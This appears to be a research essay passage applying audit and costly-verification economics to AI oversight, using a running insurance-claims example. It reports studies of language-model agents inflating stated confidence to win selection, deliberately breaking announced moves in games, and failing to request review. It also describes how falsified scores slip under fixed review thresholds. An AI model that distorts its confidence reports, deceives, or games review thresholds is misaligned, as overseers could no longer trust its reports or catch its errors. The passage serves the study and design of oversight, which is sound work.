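Reviewing flagged AI decisions is credible for much the same reason as auditing a defaulting firm. But the insurance company needs a way to make its audits of unflagged claims credible.

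### Paying someone else to audit

An overseer with no incentive to audit can hire someone who has one. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can make binding promises about the totals in its tax audit programme, but not about how it divides the audits among taxpayers, because the public cannot check the details. If it delegates the audits to a manager whose pay depends only on the public totals, it can do as well as a government with full powers of commitment. They also show that promising the same totals but keeping control of the audits works less well, because the government could still shift audits between taxpayers within those totals, whereas a pay scheme gives the person in charge different incentives.

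In Agarwal and colleagues' game, an auditor paid only for catching misbehaviour earns nothing if everyone complies. If the overseer instead pays for each audit, and pays at least the auditor's cost, full compliance with constant auditing becomes an equilibrium. The insurance company could pay an outside firm $25 per audit if each audit costs the firm $20. The contract would have to set the audit rate at 5% of unflagged claims, since the firm would otherwise want to audit them all. Payment per audit also gives the firm no reason to look carefully, a problem that arises with human reviewers generally.

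Tax and labour inspectors may care more about their success rate than about deterrence. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2013), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, model many small auditors who each try to maximise the share of their audits that uncover a violation. They fit the model to Italian audit data and calculate how much this arrangement loses compared with a policy the authority commits to. Such auditors favour cases where a violation is likely, but deterrence also requires audits where the threat of an audit has already made violations rare.

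Delegation doesn't remove the temptation to cancel the audits. The insurance company pays $25 for an audit that saves it $10, so it would give the audit firm $10 to skip one. The firm would accept, because its profit on the audit is only $5. Delegation prevents this only if the vendor would learn of the cancellation, because the company would then face many hidden claims. The company should therefore let the vendor see the contract and the number of audits carried out under it.

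The vendor could also bribe the auditor. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes paying licensed auditors more than they could earn elsewhere and revoking the licence of any auditor caught helping a taxpayer cheat. In the paper's model, this keeps taxpayers honest at a low audit rate. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for AI auditors. A judge would check every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it passes, without either model knowing which. Both models could lose points for an error found in the sample, so the auditor could not profit simply by staying silent. They have not yet tested this.

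A legal duty to audit can also make it costly to skip an audit. The insurance company saves $10 on each audit it skips, so the expected fine for skipping one has to exceed $10. If a regulator would discover one skipped audit in 50, the fine would have to be more than $500. The regulator may be tempted to stop checking companies that always comply, but counting the entries in an audit log costs it much less than reviewing claims costs the company. The duty should set a minimum rate of audits rather than a fixed number.

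Random audits are easier to sustain when they have a use besides deterrence. Graetz and colleagues describe a US programme in which tax officials audited randomly selected returns line by line, mainly to learn which returns were worth auditing in future. The insurance company could similarly use its audits of unflagged claims to track the system's error rate. If this information is worth more than $10 per audit, the company has a reason to continue even when the vendor is honest.

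### Reviews that depend on the system's record

Repeated dealings give both sides something to lose. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, models an employer and an expert who work together indefinitely. The expert might be a visa officer, who must work to find out whether each applicant qualifies and may be biased towards one decision. The employer pays a fixed wage and can verify the officer's work at a cost, lighten the workload or fire the officer.

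Ahmadzadeh defines trust as the probability that the employer does not check. Under the employer's best arrangement, trust grows each time a check confirms that the officer did the work and decided correctly. While trust is low, the employer sometimes checks both approvals and refusals, because an officer who expects little from the job might skip the work and avoid suspicion by choosing the decision they are not biased towards. Once trust is higher, the employer checks only the decision the officer is biased towards.

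The promise of a lighter workload later reduces the checks needed in every earlier period. An officer near this reward has more to lose from being fired, so a smaller chance of a check is enough. Ahmadzadeh finds that it is worth lightening the workload somewhat, however little checks cost. But an employer who cannot commit will never let the officer stop working permanently and keep drawing a salary, because when the time came it would rather fire the officer. If the officer's bias is strong, a long run of unchecked decisions in the favoured direction can also end in dismissal, even though the officer did nothing wrong.

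Because the checks are public, the employer has a reason to carry them out. An officer who saw that a scheduled check had not taken place could stop working hard. This suggests that an organisation should let a vendor see that audits are happening, but not which cases will be audited next.

For a vendor, losing the contract's future profit can serve as the penalty. If the insurance company's contract is worth $50,000 in future profit to the vendor and hiding a claim gains it $5, an audit rate of about one in 10,000 is enough to deter it, provided that it expects to lose the contract if caught. The rate has to rise to 1% when only $500 of profit remains, and back to 5% when $100 remains. A company that doesn't intend to renew the contract should therefore audit more often as the end approaches.

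In Ahmadzadeh's model, the employer comes to trust the officer more because the officer has more to lose, not because the employer has learned that the officer is honest. An overseer has no such reason to relax with an AI model that has no stake in its future use. The AI model's record is still evidence of its reliability, but only for similar cases and only until someone changes the model.

Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, also make audits depend on the taxpayer's record, but assume that the tax authority can commit. Taxpayers in their model start with a low income and switch permanently to a high income at a random time, and they can conceal the increase. The best policy is a cycle in which the authority guarantees a taxpayer no audits until they have reported low income for a set time, and then begins to audit at random.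 If an audit confirms that the taxpayer's income is low, a new audit-free period begins.

The cycles arise because the authority can also discourage concealment by treating people less and less generously the longer they report a low income. This also hurts people who really are poor, and the harm builds up over time. An audit lets the authority restore the income of those who told the truth, so the benefit of an audit grows with the time since the last one, while its cost stays the same.

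A guaranteed audit-free period is safe in this model because a high income is permanent, so a taxpayer who conceals it will still have something to hide when audits resume. The insurance company couldn't safely give its vendor an audit-free week, because the vendor could hide every doubtful claim that week and go back to flagging honestly before audits resumed. The cycle works better for lasting facts, such as whether the vendor has replaced the AI model without telling the company. The company could hold payouts a little longer for each month since its last inspection of the system, then return to the normal wait once an inspection finds no undisclosed change.

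## When should a system act within a limit and ask for review beyond it?

The insurance company has so far influenced its vendor mostly with money. It can't fine the AI model, because the model has no money. Apart from training, the overseer influences the model itself mainly by deciding what it may do, such as how much it may spend or which files it may change.

This also changes which reports are tempting to fake. The vendor gained by hiding doubt, but a system that wants to exceed its limit has to ask. It would therefore be tempted to fake its requests, and reviewers check those, as in Townsend's loans.

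### A limit with an escape clause

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an agent who knows the right action but prefers a larger one. The agent and its overseer cannot pay each other. The overseer decides only which actions the agent may take with a review and which it may take without one.

The central rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent can choose any action up to the limit or ask for a review. If the review shows that the right action is large enough, the overseer assigns that action. Otherwise, the overseer punishes the agent by assigning an action it dislikes.

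Many organisations let people act within a limit and require them to ask for approval beyond it. Managers can spend up to a budget and apply for more, and salespeople can offer discounts up to a certain percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Fiscal rules often let governments exceed deficit limits in an emergency.

Reviews produce the right action in cases that need a large one. They also let the overseer set a lower limit for all other cases, because the limit no longer has to leave room for large actions.

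### The limit at different review costs

Suppose the insurance company's system can send customers an advance while their claims are open. The right advance is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The system can identify this amount but is always inclined to pay $200 more, perhaps because its training rewarded satisfied customers.

If we measure everything in thousands of dollars, the right amount lies between 0 and 1, and the system is biased toward adding 0.2 to it. An advance that is wrong by *e* costs the company *e*², so a $100 error costs $10 and a $200 error costs $40. A review reveals the right amount. After an unjustified request, the customer gets no advance.

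Without reviews, the best limit is $800. The system pays $200 too much when the right amount is below $600. Otherwise it pays $800, which is the average right amount for those claims. The average loss is $29.33 per claim.

Now let a review cost *c*, and suppose the company reviews every claim whose right advance is above *s*. If the limit *L* is no more than 0.2, the system always pays the full limit on unreviewed claims, because it wants to pay at least 0.2 on every claim. The right amount on these claims averages *s*/2, so the best limit is *L* = *s*/2. At the threshold, the company should be indifferent between paying for a review and accepting an error of *s* − *L*, which is also *s*/2. This gives

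(*s*/2)² = *c*, so *s* = 2√*c* and *L* = √*c*

| Cost of a review | Limit without review | Right amounts reviewed | Share of claims reviewed | Average cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (0.01) | $100 (0.1) | Above $200 | 80% | $8.67 |
| $22.50 (0.0225) | $150 (0.15) | Above $300 | 70% | $18.00 |
| Just below $40 (0.04) | $200 (0.2) | Above $400 | 60% | $29.33 |
| Above $40 | $800 (0.8) | None | 0% | $29.33 |

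As reviews become more expensive, the company at first reviews slightly fewer claims and raises the limit a little. When a review costs $40, the company stops reviewing altogether and raises the limit from $200 to $800.

The jump happens at $40 because that is how much the company loses when the system overpays by $200. Suppose the limit is $200 and the company reviews claims above $400. If it raises both figures by $100, it no longer reviews claims between $400 and $500, which are a tenth of all claims. But the system can now overpay by the full $200 on claims below $100, which are also a tenth. The limit still binds on a $400-wide range of claims and is still correct for them on average, so the losses there don't change.

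Each $100 increase in the limit therefore replaces the cost of a review with a $40 loss on a tenth of the claims. Raising the limit is worthwhile only if a review costs more than $40, and then every increase is worthwhile until no reviews are left. At exactly $40, all limits from $200 to $800 are equally good.

Huang and colleagues find that an individual worker's effort to check AI output can jump similarly. When the first bit of checking is relatively burdensome, workers either don't check at all or check substantially.

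### When other rules do better

The table shows the best rules that consist of a limit and an escape clause. Halac and Yared prove that, among all rules without random reviews, none does better if the review cost is low enough. The same is true at any review cost if the agent always prefers a larger action. Such an agent always takes the largest action allowed without review, so the action is the same in every unreviewed case, like the constant payment in Townsend's model.

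In the insurance example, the condition guarantees the result only when a review costs up to about $2.67. When reviews cost more, the overseer may do better by reviewing only the cases in the middle.

At a review cost of $22.50, for instance, the company could keep the $150 limit but also let the system pay exactly $850 without a review. The system would choose $850 whenever the right amount was above about $622. The share of claims reviewed would fall from 70% to 32%, and the average cost from $18.00 to $16.27. The system would not use the new option for small claims. When the right amount is $300, its preferred payment is $500, which is equally far from $150 and $850. For smaller amounts, $150 is closer to its preferred payment, so it would choose $150.

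Under this arrangement, the company must knowingly overpay some customers. Suppose the right advance is $600 but the system prefers to pay $800. It would rather pay $850 without a review than ask for one and have the advance set at $600. To get it to ask, the company must promise an advance of $750 after the review, which the system ranks equally with $850. The company must then keep that promise even though the review has shown that $600 is right.

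Reviewing claims in the middle range can still be worthwhile when a review costs more than $40. At $41 per review, the company could let the system pay up to $133 or exactly $800 without review, and check claims between about $267 and $549. The average cost would be $22.20, compared with $29.33 without reviews. Reviews therefore end suddenly at $40 because the system is held to a single limit.

### If the overseer will not punish an unjustified request

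The limit rule also depends on the company keeping its threat to pay nothing if the system asks for a review when it should have acted alone. Suppose again that a review costs $22.50, and that the right advance on a claim is $250. The system is supposed to pay $150 without asking. If it asks anyway, the review shows that $250 is right. By then the company would rather pay the $250 than carry out its threat, so a system that expects this will ask.

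Halac and Yared analyse an overseer who always chooses what is best once the review is over. This rules out middle reviews, because the overseer would not knowingly overpay. Whenever reviews are worth having, the best rule is again a limit with an escape clause. But the threat of punishment no longer deters requests, so only the agent's own cost of asking can.

Suppose the system's loss is also the square of the distance from its target, and asking for a review costs it as much as the review costs the company. The limit then falls to $50, and the system asks for a review whenever the right amount is above $100. When the right amount is $100, the system's target is $300. Paying $50 leaves it $250 short, a loss of $62.50, while a review that grants $100 leaves it $200 short, a loss of $40. The $22.50 difference equals the cost of asking. The company now reviews 90% of claims instead of 70%,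 and its average cost rises from $18.00 to $20.33.

If requesting review costs the system nothing, it requests review of every claim. Any limit that is right on average for the unreviewed claims is too low for the largest of them, so the system requests review of those. The company then lowers the limit to suit the remaining claims, which leads to more requests, until every claim is reviewed. Halac and Yared suggest that an overseer in this position may want to make requests costly for the agent. To restore the original $300 threshold, each request would have to cost the system $82.50.

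### Several claimants and few reviewers

The rules so far treat each request separately, but when several systems compete for the same resource, reviewing one system's claim can also discourage false claims by the others.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an overseer who has one object that every agent wants, and who wants to give it to the agent for whom it is most valuable. The best rule names a favoured agent and a threshold. If all the other agents report values below the threshold, the overseer gives the favoured agent the object without checking anyone. Otherwise, the overseer checks the agent with the highest report and hands over the object if the report is true.

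Suppose three AI agents want the same block of computing time. Its value to each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and a check costs $80. Giving the block to the favoured agent without a check is worth $500 on average. If the best rival claim is $400, choosing the more valuable of the two uses is worth $580 on average, or $500 after paying for the check, so the threshold is $400. Both rivals' values fall below it 16% of the time, and the overseer then skips the check and saves $80.

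No agent gains by exaggerating under this rule, because a rival can win only by passing a check, and the favoured agent gets the block without a check only when the others' claims are low, which its own report can't affect. The overseer never needs more than one check, however many agents compete. The drawback is that the favoured agent may receive the block when it has almost no use for it.

The rule assumes that the overseer can withhold the object from an agent that lied, but the overseer can't do this if it checks only after the agent has used the computing time. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a winner who faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist.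 An agent then gains less by exaggerating, because a very high claim is no more likely to win than one just above the threshold.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study agents who each want as much as possible of a divisible resource, such as a budget, from an overseer with a fixed number of auditors. In their scheme, agents that request less than a cut-off receive the cut-off amount with no risk of an audit. Agents that request more enter a pool for random audits. Those that pass an audit receive all they asked for, those caught lying receive nothing, and those that aren't audited may receive less than they requested.

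In the paper's example, two agents share one auditor. If we set the largest possible need at $1,000, the basic amount is $161. The table shows what happens to three honest requests.

| Request | Chance of an audit | Amount received if audited | Amount received if not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | n/a | $161 |
| $300 | 30% | $300 | $230 |
| $800 | 77% | $800 | $688 |

A false request for $300 has a 70% chance of bringing in $230, which is worth $161 on average. A false request for $800 is also worth $161, because the higher chance of an audit offsets the larger payment. An agent therefore can't get more on average by lying than by taking the basic amount. Honest agents with large needs gain from an audit, since it is the only way to receive the full amount.

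This arrangement also improves on Halac and Yared's fixed rule, which reviews a request either always or never. Brzustowski and Erlanson compare the two for an agent that always wants more and an overseer that pays for each audit. In the case they plot, the fixed rule audits every request above $500, which is half of all requests. Their formulas imply that the random rule starts auditing at about $334, audits any given request with a probability of at most 77%, and audits 37% of all requests. Its combined cost of audits and misallocated money is about 23% lower than the fixed rule's.

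Random audits save money because giving unaudited agents less than they request helps deter lies. But the overseer has to be willing to underpay agents it believes to be honest. Halac and Yared also note that checking whether an overseer chose audits at random with the promised odds is harder than checking whether it carried out a requested review.

### What the overseer gains from a proposal

Sometimes the overseer wants the system to find the best of many options. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a system that knows each option's value but has its own preferences and may lie. The overseer can inspect any option at a cost, choose one without inspecting it, or ask the system for a proposal.

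Suppose a company has 100 possible repairs for a fault. Each has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, and a working repair is worth $1,000. Testing a repair costs $9. If the company tests them one by one until one works, it earns about $63 on average after paying for the tests. If it asks the system for one proposal and accepts it only if it passes a test, it earns about $628 on average. The system gains nothing by proposing a repair that will fail, even if it prefers some working repairs to others.

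Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that an overseer who inspects options without consulting the system can do worse than the best possible rule by a factor that grows with the number of options. An overseer who accepts only tested proposals can also do badly. For example, if tests cost more than any option is worth, the overseer should choose the option with the highest average value without testing it.

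The overseer can test one proposal or choose by average value without a test. When consulting the system is free, the better of these two methods always gives the overseer at least a third of what the best possible rule would, and at least half if all inspections cost the same. The overseer only needs to know how valuable the options are likely to be, not what the system prefers.

These guarantees compare the simple methods with the best rule when inspections cost money. An overseer who could inspect everything for free would always find the best option, and no rule with paid inspections can guarantee a fixed share of that result. In the repair example, free tests would be worth about $634, so the company loses about $6. But testing all 100 repairs at $9 each would cost $900, more than they are worth on average.

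### Spending limits and permissions for AI agents

An organisation might let an AI agent make purchases up to a fixed amount, or let it edit files in one folder but require approval before it changes a live system. Halac and Yared's rule fits these arrangements if the agent tends to seek a larger budget or wider access than it should have. This is plausible if its training rewarded finishing tasks without penalising spending or risk, because more money or access makes the agent more likely to finish.

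The company doesn't need to know exactly how much more the agent wants in order to set the limit and threshold. In the insurance example, if a review costs $22.50, the best limit is $150 and the best threshold is $300 for any system that wants to overpay by more than $150. The size of the bias matters only for deciding whether reviews are worth having. If the agent instead does too little, for example by refusing reasonable refunds, the company needs a minimum rather than a maximum.

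An agent with reason to exceed its limit may still fail to ask for review, as agents often did in Trinh and colleagues' experiments. If the insurance system never asks, a customer who should receive $900 gets $150. The overseer would then need to train the system on the rule and test whether it asks, because stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect on the models Mohamadi and colleagues studied.

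The limit must also apply to something the overseer can measure. An agent with a $150 limit per payment could send $600 in four payments, so the limit should cover the total paid on each claim. A spending limit also does little to prevent cheap but harmful actions, such as deleting records. The overseer can require permission for those kinds of action, whatever they cost.

The threat to refuse is hard to believe when the request is for an amount of money. If the company paid nothing after an unjustified request, it would punish the customer, who needs an advance and did nothing wrong. The company could program the refusal into its payment software, but it would face pressure to make exceptions as soon as customers complained.

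A threat to refuse is easier to believe when the decision is yes or no. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), the overseer punishes a lie by making the decision the agent didn't want, which is also the decision the overseer would have made if the agent had told the truth. Similarly, if an agent asks to delete a database and a reviewer finds no good reason for deleting it, the organisation would want to refuse even if it weren't trying to punish the agent.

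Refusing a needless request leaves the agent no worse off than if it had never asked, so it can request every permission that might be useful, and the reviewers have to examine each request. The overseer could limit the agent to, say, ten requests a day, so that a needless request in the morning might prevent it from getting a useful permission in the afternoon. This limit is also easier to enforce than a punishment after a review, because the overseer can turn down the eleventh request without finding out whether it was justified. However, some justified requests will go unanswered, so the limit should leave room for days when the agent has unusually many of them.

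## What if the system can distort the report that triggers review?

Most of the models so far assume that a false report costs nothing to make, but distortion often takes effort. A policyholder who exaggerates fire losses has to produce receipts for things that never burned. Picard, in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, uses the term "costly state falsification" for spending resources to keep a false claim from being detected. The cost of lying can partly replace an audit, but a sharp threshold for review loses much of that benefit.

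### Three faults in a score

Suppose the insurance company's system gives a claim a score of 2% when the true chance of error is 18%. The score may be the system's best estimate but inaccurate. This is miscalibration, which nobody has introduced deliberately for gain. Or training may have unintentionally pushed the scores down, for instance because flagged claims counted as failures. Or the vendor or the model itself may have a better estimate and report a different one, which is falsification.

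If scores have been piling up just under a 10% threshold, the company can learn something about the cause by lowering the threshold to 8%. If the vendor is falsifying scores, the pile will move to just under 8% as soon as the vendor hears of the change. If the pile comes from a habit the system learned in training, it will probably stay just under 10%. There is no reason to expect ordinary miscalibration to produce a pile at the threshold.

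The cause of bad scores matters because companies usually correct them by comparing them with past results. If 18% of the claims scored at 2% turn out to be wrong, the company can read "2%" as "18%". This works for miscalibration as long as the errors stay the same, but a vendor that falsifies its scores can change them again after the correction.

### What the best contract looks like when lying has a price

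*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a contract between two parties, one of whom sees the state and can make it look different at a cost. Suppose a firm can hide a dollar of its return from an investor by spending 30 cents. If the contract takes 50 cents of every extra dollar the firm shows, the firm saves 20 cents on each dollar it hides. If the contract takes 30 cents or less, the firm gains nothing by hiding money.

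A contract that prevents falsification therefore can't let the payment jump or rise faster than the cost of hiding. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best such contract has a constant payment over a range of low returns. Over a range of high returns, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of return. Under a mild further condition, the whole schedule consists of straight lines.

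Preventing all falsification is not always worthwhile. The best contract may leave the firm some reason to falsify, though never at the highest returns. Lacker and Weinberg give simple conditions under which the best contract involves no falsification.

Townsend's contract can start audits abruptly at a threshold because a firm that lies would report a low return, which triggers an audit. But if AI decisions are flagged for review at a score of 10%, a system can avoid review entirely by lowering a reported score only slightly, from 10.1% to 9.9%.

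### The same threshold with distorted scores

In the running example, suppose that avoiding a flag is worth $5 to the vendor and that each percentage point of understatement costs it $1. With the threshold at 10%, the vendor profits by understating any claim whose error probability is between 10% and 15%, so it reports all of these claims at just under 10%.

Reviews fall from 500 a day to 250, which saves the company $5,000. But about 31 of the 250 hidden claims are wrong, and those errors cost it $6,250, so its total cost rises from $15,000 to $16,250. The vendor spends $625 a day on the distortion.

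The company could respond by lowering the threshold to 5%. The vendor would then hide the claims between 5% and 10% and flag everything above 10%, which is what the company originally wanted. This is tolerated falsification, and it has two drawbacks. The vendor still spends $625 a day and will want to recover it in its fee. And a quarter of all claims now have a nearly uninformative score just below 5%, so the company can't use those scores to decide, for example, which unflagged claims to audit.

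Lacker and Weinberg's contract suggests removing the jump instead. After each score arrives, the company could draw a new threshold for that claim at random, uniformly between 7.5% and 12.5%. Within this range, lowering the score by one point reduces the chance of a review by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth a fifth of $5, or $1, to the vendor, which is exactly what lowering the score by a point costs. With a slightly wider range, the vendor does strictly better by reporting honestly.

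| Rule | Claims with false scores | Reviews a day | Company's daily cost | Vendor's daily spending on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold, honest scores | 0 | 500 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 10% threshold | 250 | 250 | $16,250 | $625 |
| 5% threshold | 250 | 500 | $15,000 | $625 |
| Random threshold, 7.5–12.5% | 0 | 500 | $15,104 | $0 |

The random threshold costs the company $104 a day more than the ideal because it reviews some claims below 10% and skips some above it. If the vendor passes on its own costs, the random threshold is still much cheaper than the 5% threshold.

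### When distortion is cheap or its cost is unknown

Lowering the threshold works only if the company knows what distortion costs. Suppose it sets the threshold at 5%, but each point of understatement costs the vendor 50 cents instead of $1. The vendor can then lower a score by 10 points, so it hides every claim with a true score up to 15%, and the company again pays $16,250. If each point costs $2, the vendor can lower a score by only 2.5 points, so the company reviews 625 claims and pays about $15,313.

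If distorting a report costs less than 50 cents a point, the vendor can report some claims above 10% as having no risk, and no fixed threshold will catch them unless the company reviews everything. A random threshold works better. At 25 cents a point, it has to range from 0 to 20% to keep the vendor honest, and the company's total cost is about $16,667. A fixed threshold would catch nothing at that price, because the vendor could report every claim at zero.

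As distortion gets even easier, the chance of review has to depend less on the score. If distortion took no effort, every claim would need the same chance of review, so claims would have to be selected at random.

Falsifying a score may well be close to free for an AI vendor, because the main expense is building the distortion, which happens only once. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that made them run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Once engineers had written the software, using it in another car cost almost nothing. Code that subtracts five points from every score is just as cheap to reuse.

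A vendor that understates the scores risks exposure if someone compares them with results, but this risk is small for small distortions. If claims scored at 2% are wrong 18% of the time, a handful of audits will expose the distortion. If claims scored at just under 10% are wrong 12.5% of the time, the company needs nearly 600 audits to make chance an unlikely explanation. It may notice the cluster of scores just below 10% much sooner, without auditing anything, but a careful vendor could spread the false scores out.

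### Reports that gather below a line

People do respond to known thresholds in this way. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. According to a 2015 federal indictment, Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 each until bank staff asked him about them. He then took out about $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals, each below $10,000. Hastert pleaded guilty to evading the reporting rule. American law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legitimate, which makes it riskier to stay below the threshold this way.

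Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found the same pattern among Spanish companies. A special unit of the tax authority more closely monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million, and unusually many companies report revenue just below that figure. The effect is stronger in industries where transactions leave a longer paper trail, which suggests that companies avoid the unit most where its extra monitoring would uncover the most.

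Reports can cluster just below a threshold and still be true. A company can turn away customers in December to keep its revenue under €6 million. An AI system could likewise change its decision on a claim to one it is more confident in, which may help or hurt the customer. The small models that Wang and colleagues trained under targeted audits showed only a slight excess of answers below the audit threshold, so the evidence for this clustering is much weaker in AI training than in taxes and banking.

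### How well stated confidence tracks errors

Language models' confidence estimates can be poor triggers for review even when the models have no incentive to distort them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then gave each finished program change to another copy of the same model and asked how likely the change was to be correct.

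| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance that a success scores higher than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column matters most for a review threshold. It shows how often a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, which should usually happen if the score is useful. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and the models did little better.

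The models also often missed failures when asked directly. When they reviewed work that had failed, they put the chance of success at 70% or more in 72% of cases. That share fell to 45% when Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered the estimates for failures more than those for successes, which would help a reviewer tell the two apart, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount.

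Asking earlier did not solve the problem. Copies given only the task, before work began, separated successes from failures slightly better than copies given the finished code, perhaps because plausible code raises confidence. When copies were shown the work in progress, their confidence fell as it went on, but by about the same amount for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. An overseer who sent a person to help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted good work about as often as bad work.

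A simple statistical correction made GPT's estimates almost perfectly calibrated. But a model that gives every task a 35% chance of success is also perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 35% of the time, and an overseer can't use its scores to choose which tasks to review. Calibration can even improve while the ability to rank cases gets worse. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure in which several agents revise their confidence together. It cut the average squared error of their confidence from 0.414 to 0.198. Yet when the researchers used the revised confidence to choose which agents' search results to keep, the quality of the results fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1.

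Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, points to evidence that models' confidence on hard tasks is inversely related to their accuracy, and argues that a fixed correction fitted to old data can't repair this. If so, flagging decisions whose confidence falls below a threshold would send reviewers the ones that need review least.

Confidence is more informative on some other tasks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports tests on MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam for language models. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group. When they divided 200 checks in proportion to group size, their accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so the grouping helped a little. When they checked the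 same number of answers in every group, the typical error rose to 4.56 points, because many of the checks went to confidence levels that the model rarely stated.

The insurance company could use scores in the same way when it audits unflagged claims. It would audit some claims at every score, so a false score could move a claim from one group to another but couldn't rule out an audit.

### When a model has a reason to sound confident

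Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models distort their stated confidence when doing so raises their payoff. In their setup, six agents each answer a search query, and a coordinator keeps the two answers with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked it to state its confidence again under various payoffs. They tested two small versions of Qwen3 and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

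When the agents learned that selection would be rewarded, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request. Of those that could cross the cut-off, 95.8% did so. The researchers then added the Brier score as a penalty, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. On its own, this penalty is lowest on average when an agent reports its true confidence. Combined with the reward for selection, it reduced the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off.

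Zhou and colleagues explain why a penalty of this kind can't stop distortion near a threshold. If crossing brings a benefit *b*, the agent has to shift its report by *d*, and η is the weight of the penalty, then crossing pays whenever

*b* > η*d*²

The vendor gets the full benefit of hiding a claim as soon as the reported score crosses the threshold, while the penalty for a small shift is tiny. Suppose the insurance company used such a penalty in place of the $1 per point. With a weight of $2,000, the vendor would still hide claims up to 5 points above the threshold, since 2,000 × 0.05² = $5. With a weight of $50,000, it would hide claims only up to 1 point above, and the damage would be just $50 a day. But few vendors would sign that contract, because a vendor that honestly scored a claim at 5% would owe $125 if the decision was right and $45,125 if it was wrong.

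These agents responded strongly to a payoff stated in a prompt, but the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely reacted to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Changing a number may be easier for a model than declining to answer. So an overseer can't assume that a system that ignores one incentive will ignore another.

Models make some false statements deliberately, at least in the sense that they write down the plan first. In *When Agents Lie*, three leading models played six games over ten rounds and announced their moves publicly. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the moves that broke an announcement already appeared in the model's private plan. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. If the insurance company tested its system on one kind of claim and found honest scores, it would still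 know little about the system's honesty on other kinds.

### When random selection beats triage by confidence

An overseer may do better to ignore scores this unreliable. *One Human, N Agents* (2026) by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, considers one person dividing a limited number of audits among many language-model agents. The agents' confidence is miscalibrated, and one agent's misplaced confidence tends to coincide with another's. Random audits can then do better than audits of the least confident outputs.

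A version of the insurance example shows how this can happen. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 daily claims involve a new type of policy that the system misreads. It gets 30% of these claims wrong but gives each one an error score of 2%. It gets 5% of the other 800 wrong and accurately scores them at 5%. That makes about 100 errors a day. If the company has time for 250 reviews and picks the claims with the highest scores, it catches 12 or 13 errors. If it picks 250 claims at random, it catches about 25.

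The result depends on how bad the scores are. Gibbs and colleagues found the opposite on their data, where threshold-based methods needed considerably fewer audits than random selection. Random selection has to cover 90% of all decisions to let no more than 10% of errors escape. In one of their tests, GPT-5.4 judged eight times whether another model's response to a harmful request was safe, and the share of "safe" votes was the score. The score averaged 83% for safe responses and only 5% for unsafe ones. Scores that separate safe from unsafe responses this clearly make triage far better than chance.

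Their theory also covers an adversary that chooses the errors and scores. The overseer looks for a score above which no errors occur. If 10% of errors may again escape, the best strategy it can be sure of is to review everything below that score with 90% probability and otherwise skip the review. If the adversary gives even a few errors the top score, no safe range exists, and the overseer has to review 90% of all decisions at random. The insurance company was in the same position when distortion was free.

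### Comparing the remedies

An overseer can stop the vendor from entering a lower score by getting the score from a separate model, but this doesn't help with mistakes that the two models share. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks before work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, likewise found that confident errors recur across models from different companies more often than chance would explain. Agreement between an insurer's two systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

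A separate check helps more if it provides something other than a second opinion. The test in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) examines what happens to a confident prediction when part of the evidence behind it fails. When 20% of cases could be reviewed, it identified 88.9% of the confident predictions that proved brittle in a separate trial. Ordinary confidence scores and similar measures identified between 31.8% and 37.4%, and random selection would identify about 20%. Brittle predictions are not necessarily wrong, but a person has good reason to review a claim decision that would change if one document proved unreliable.

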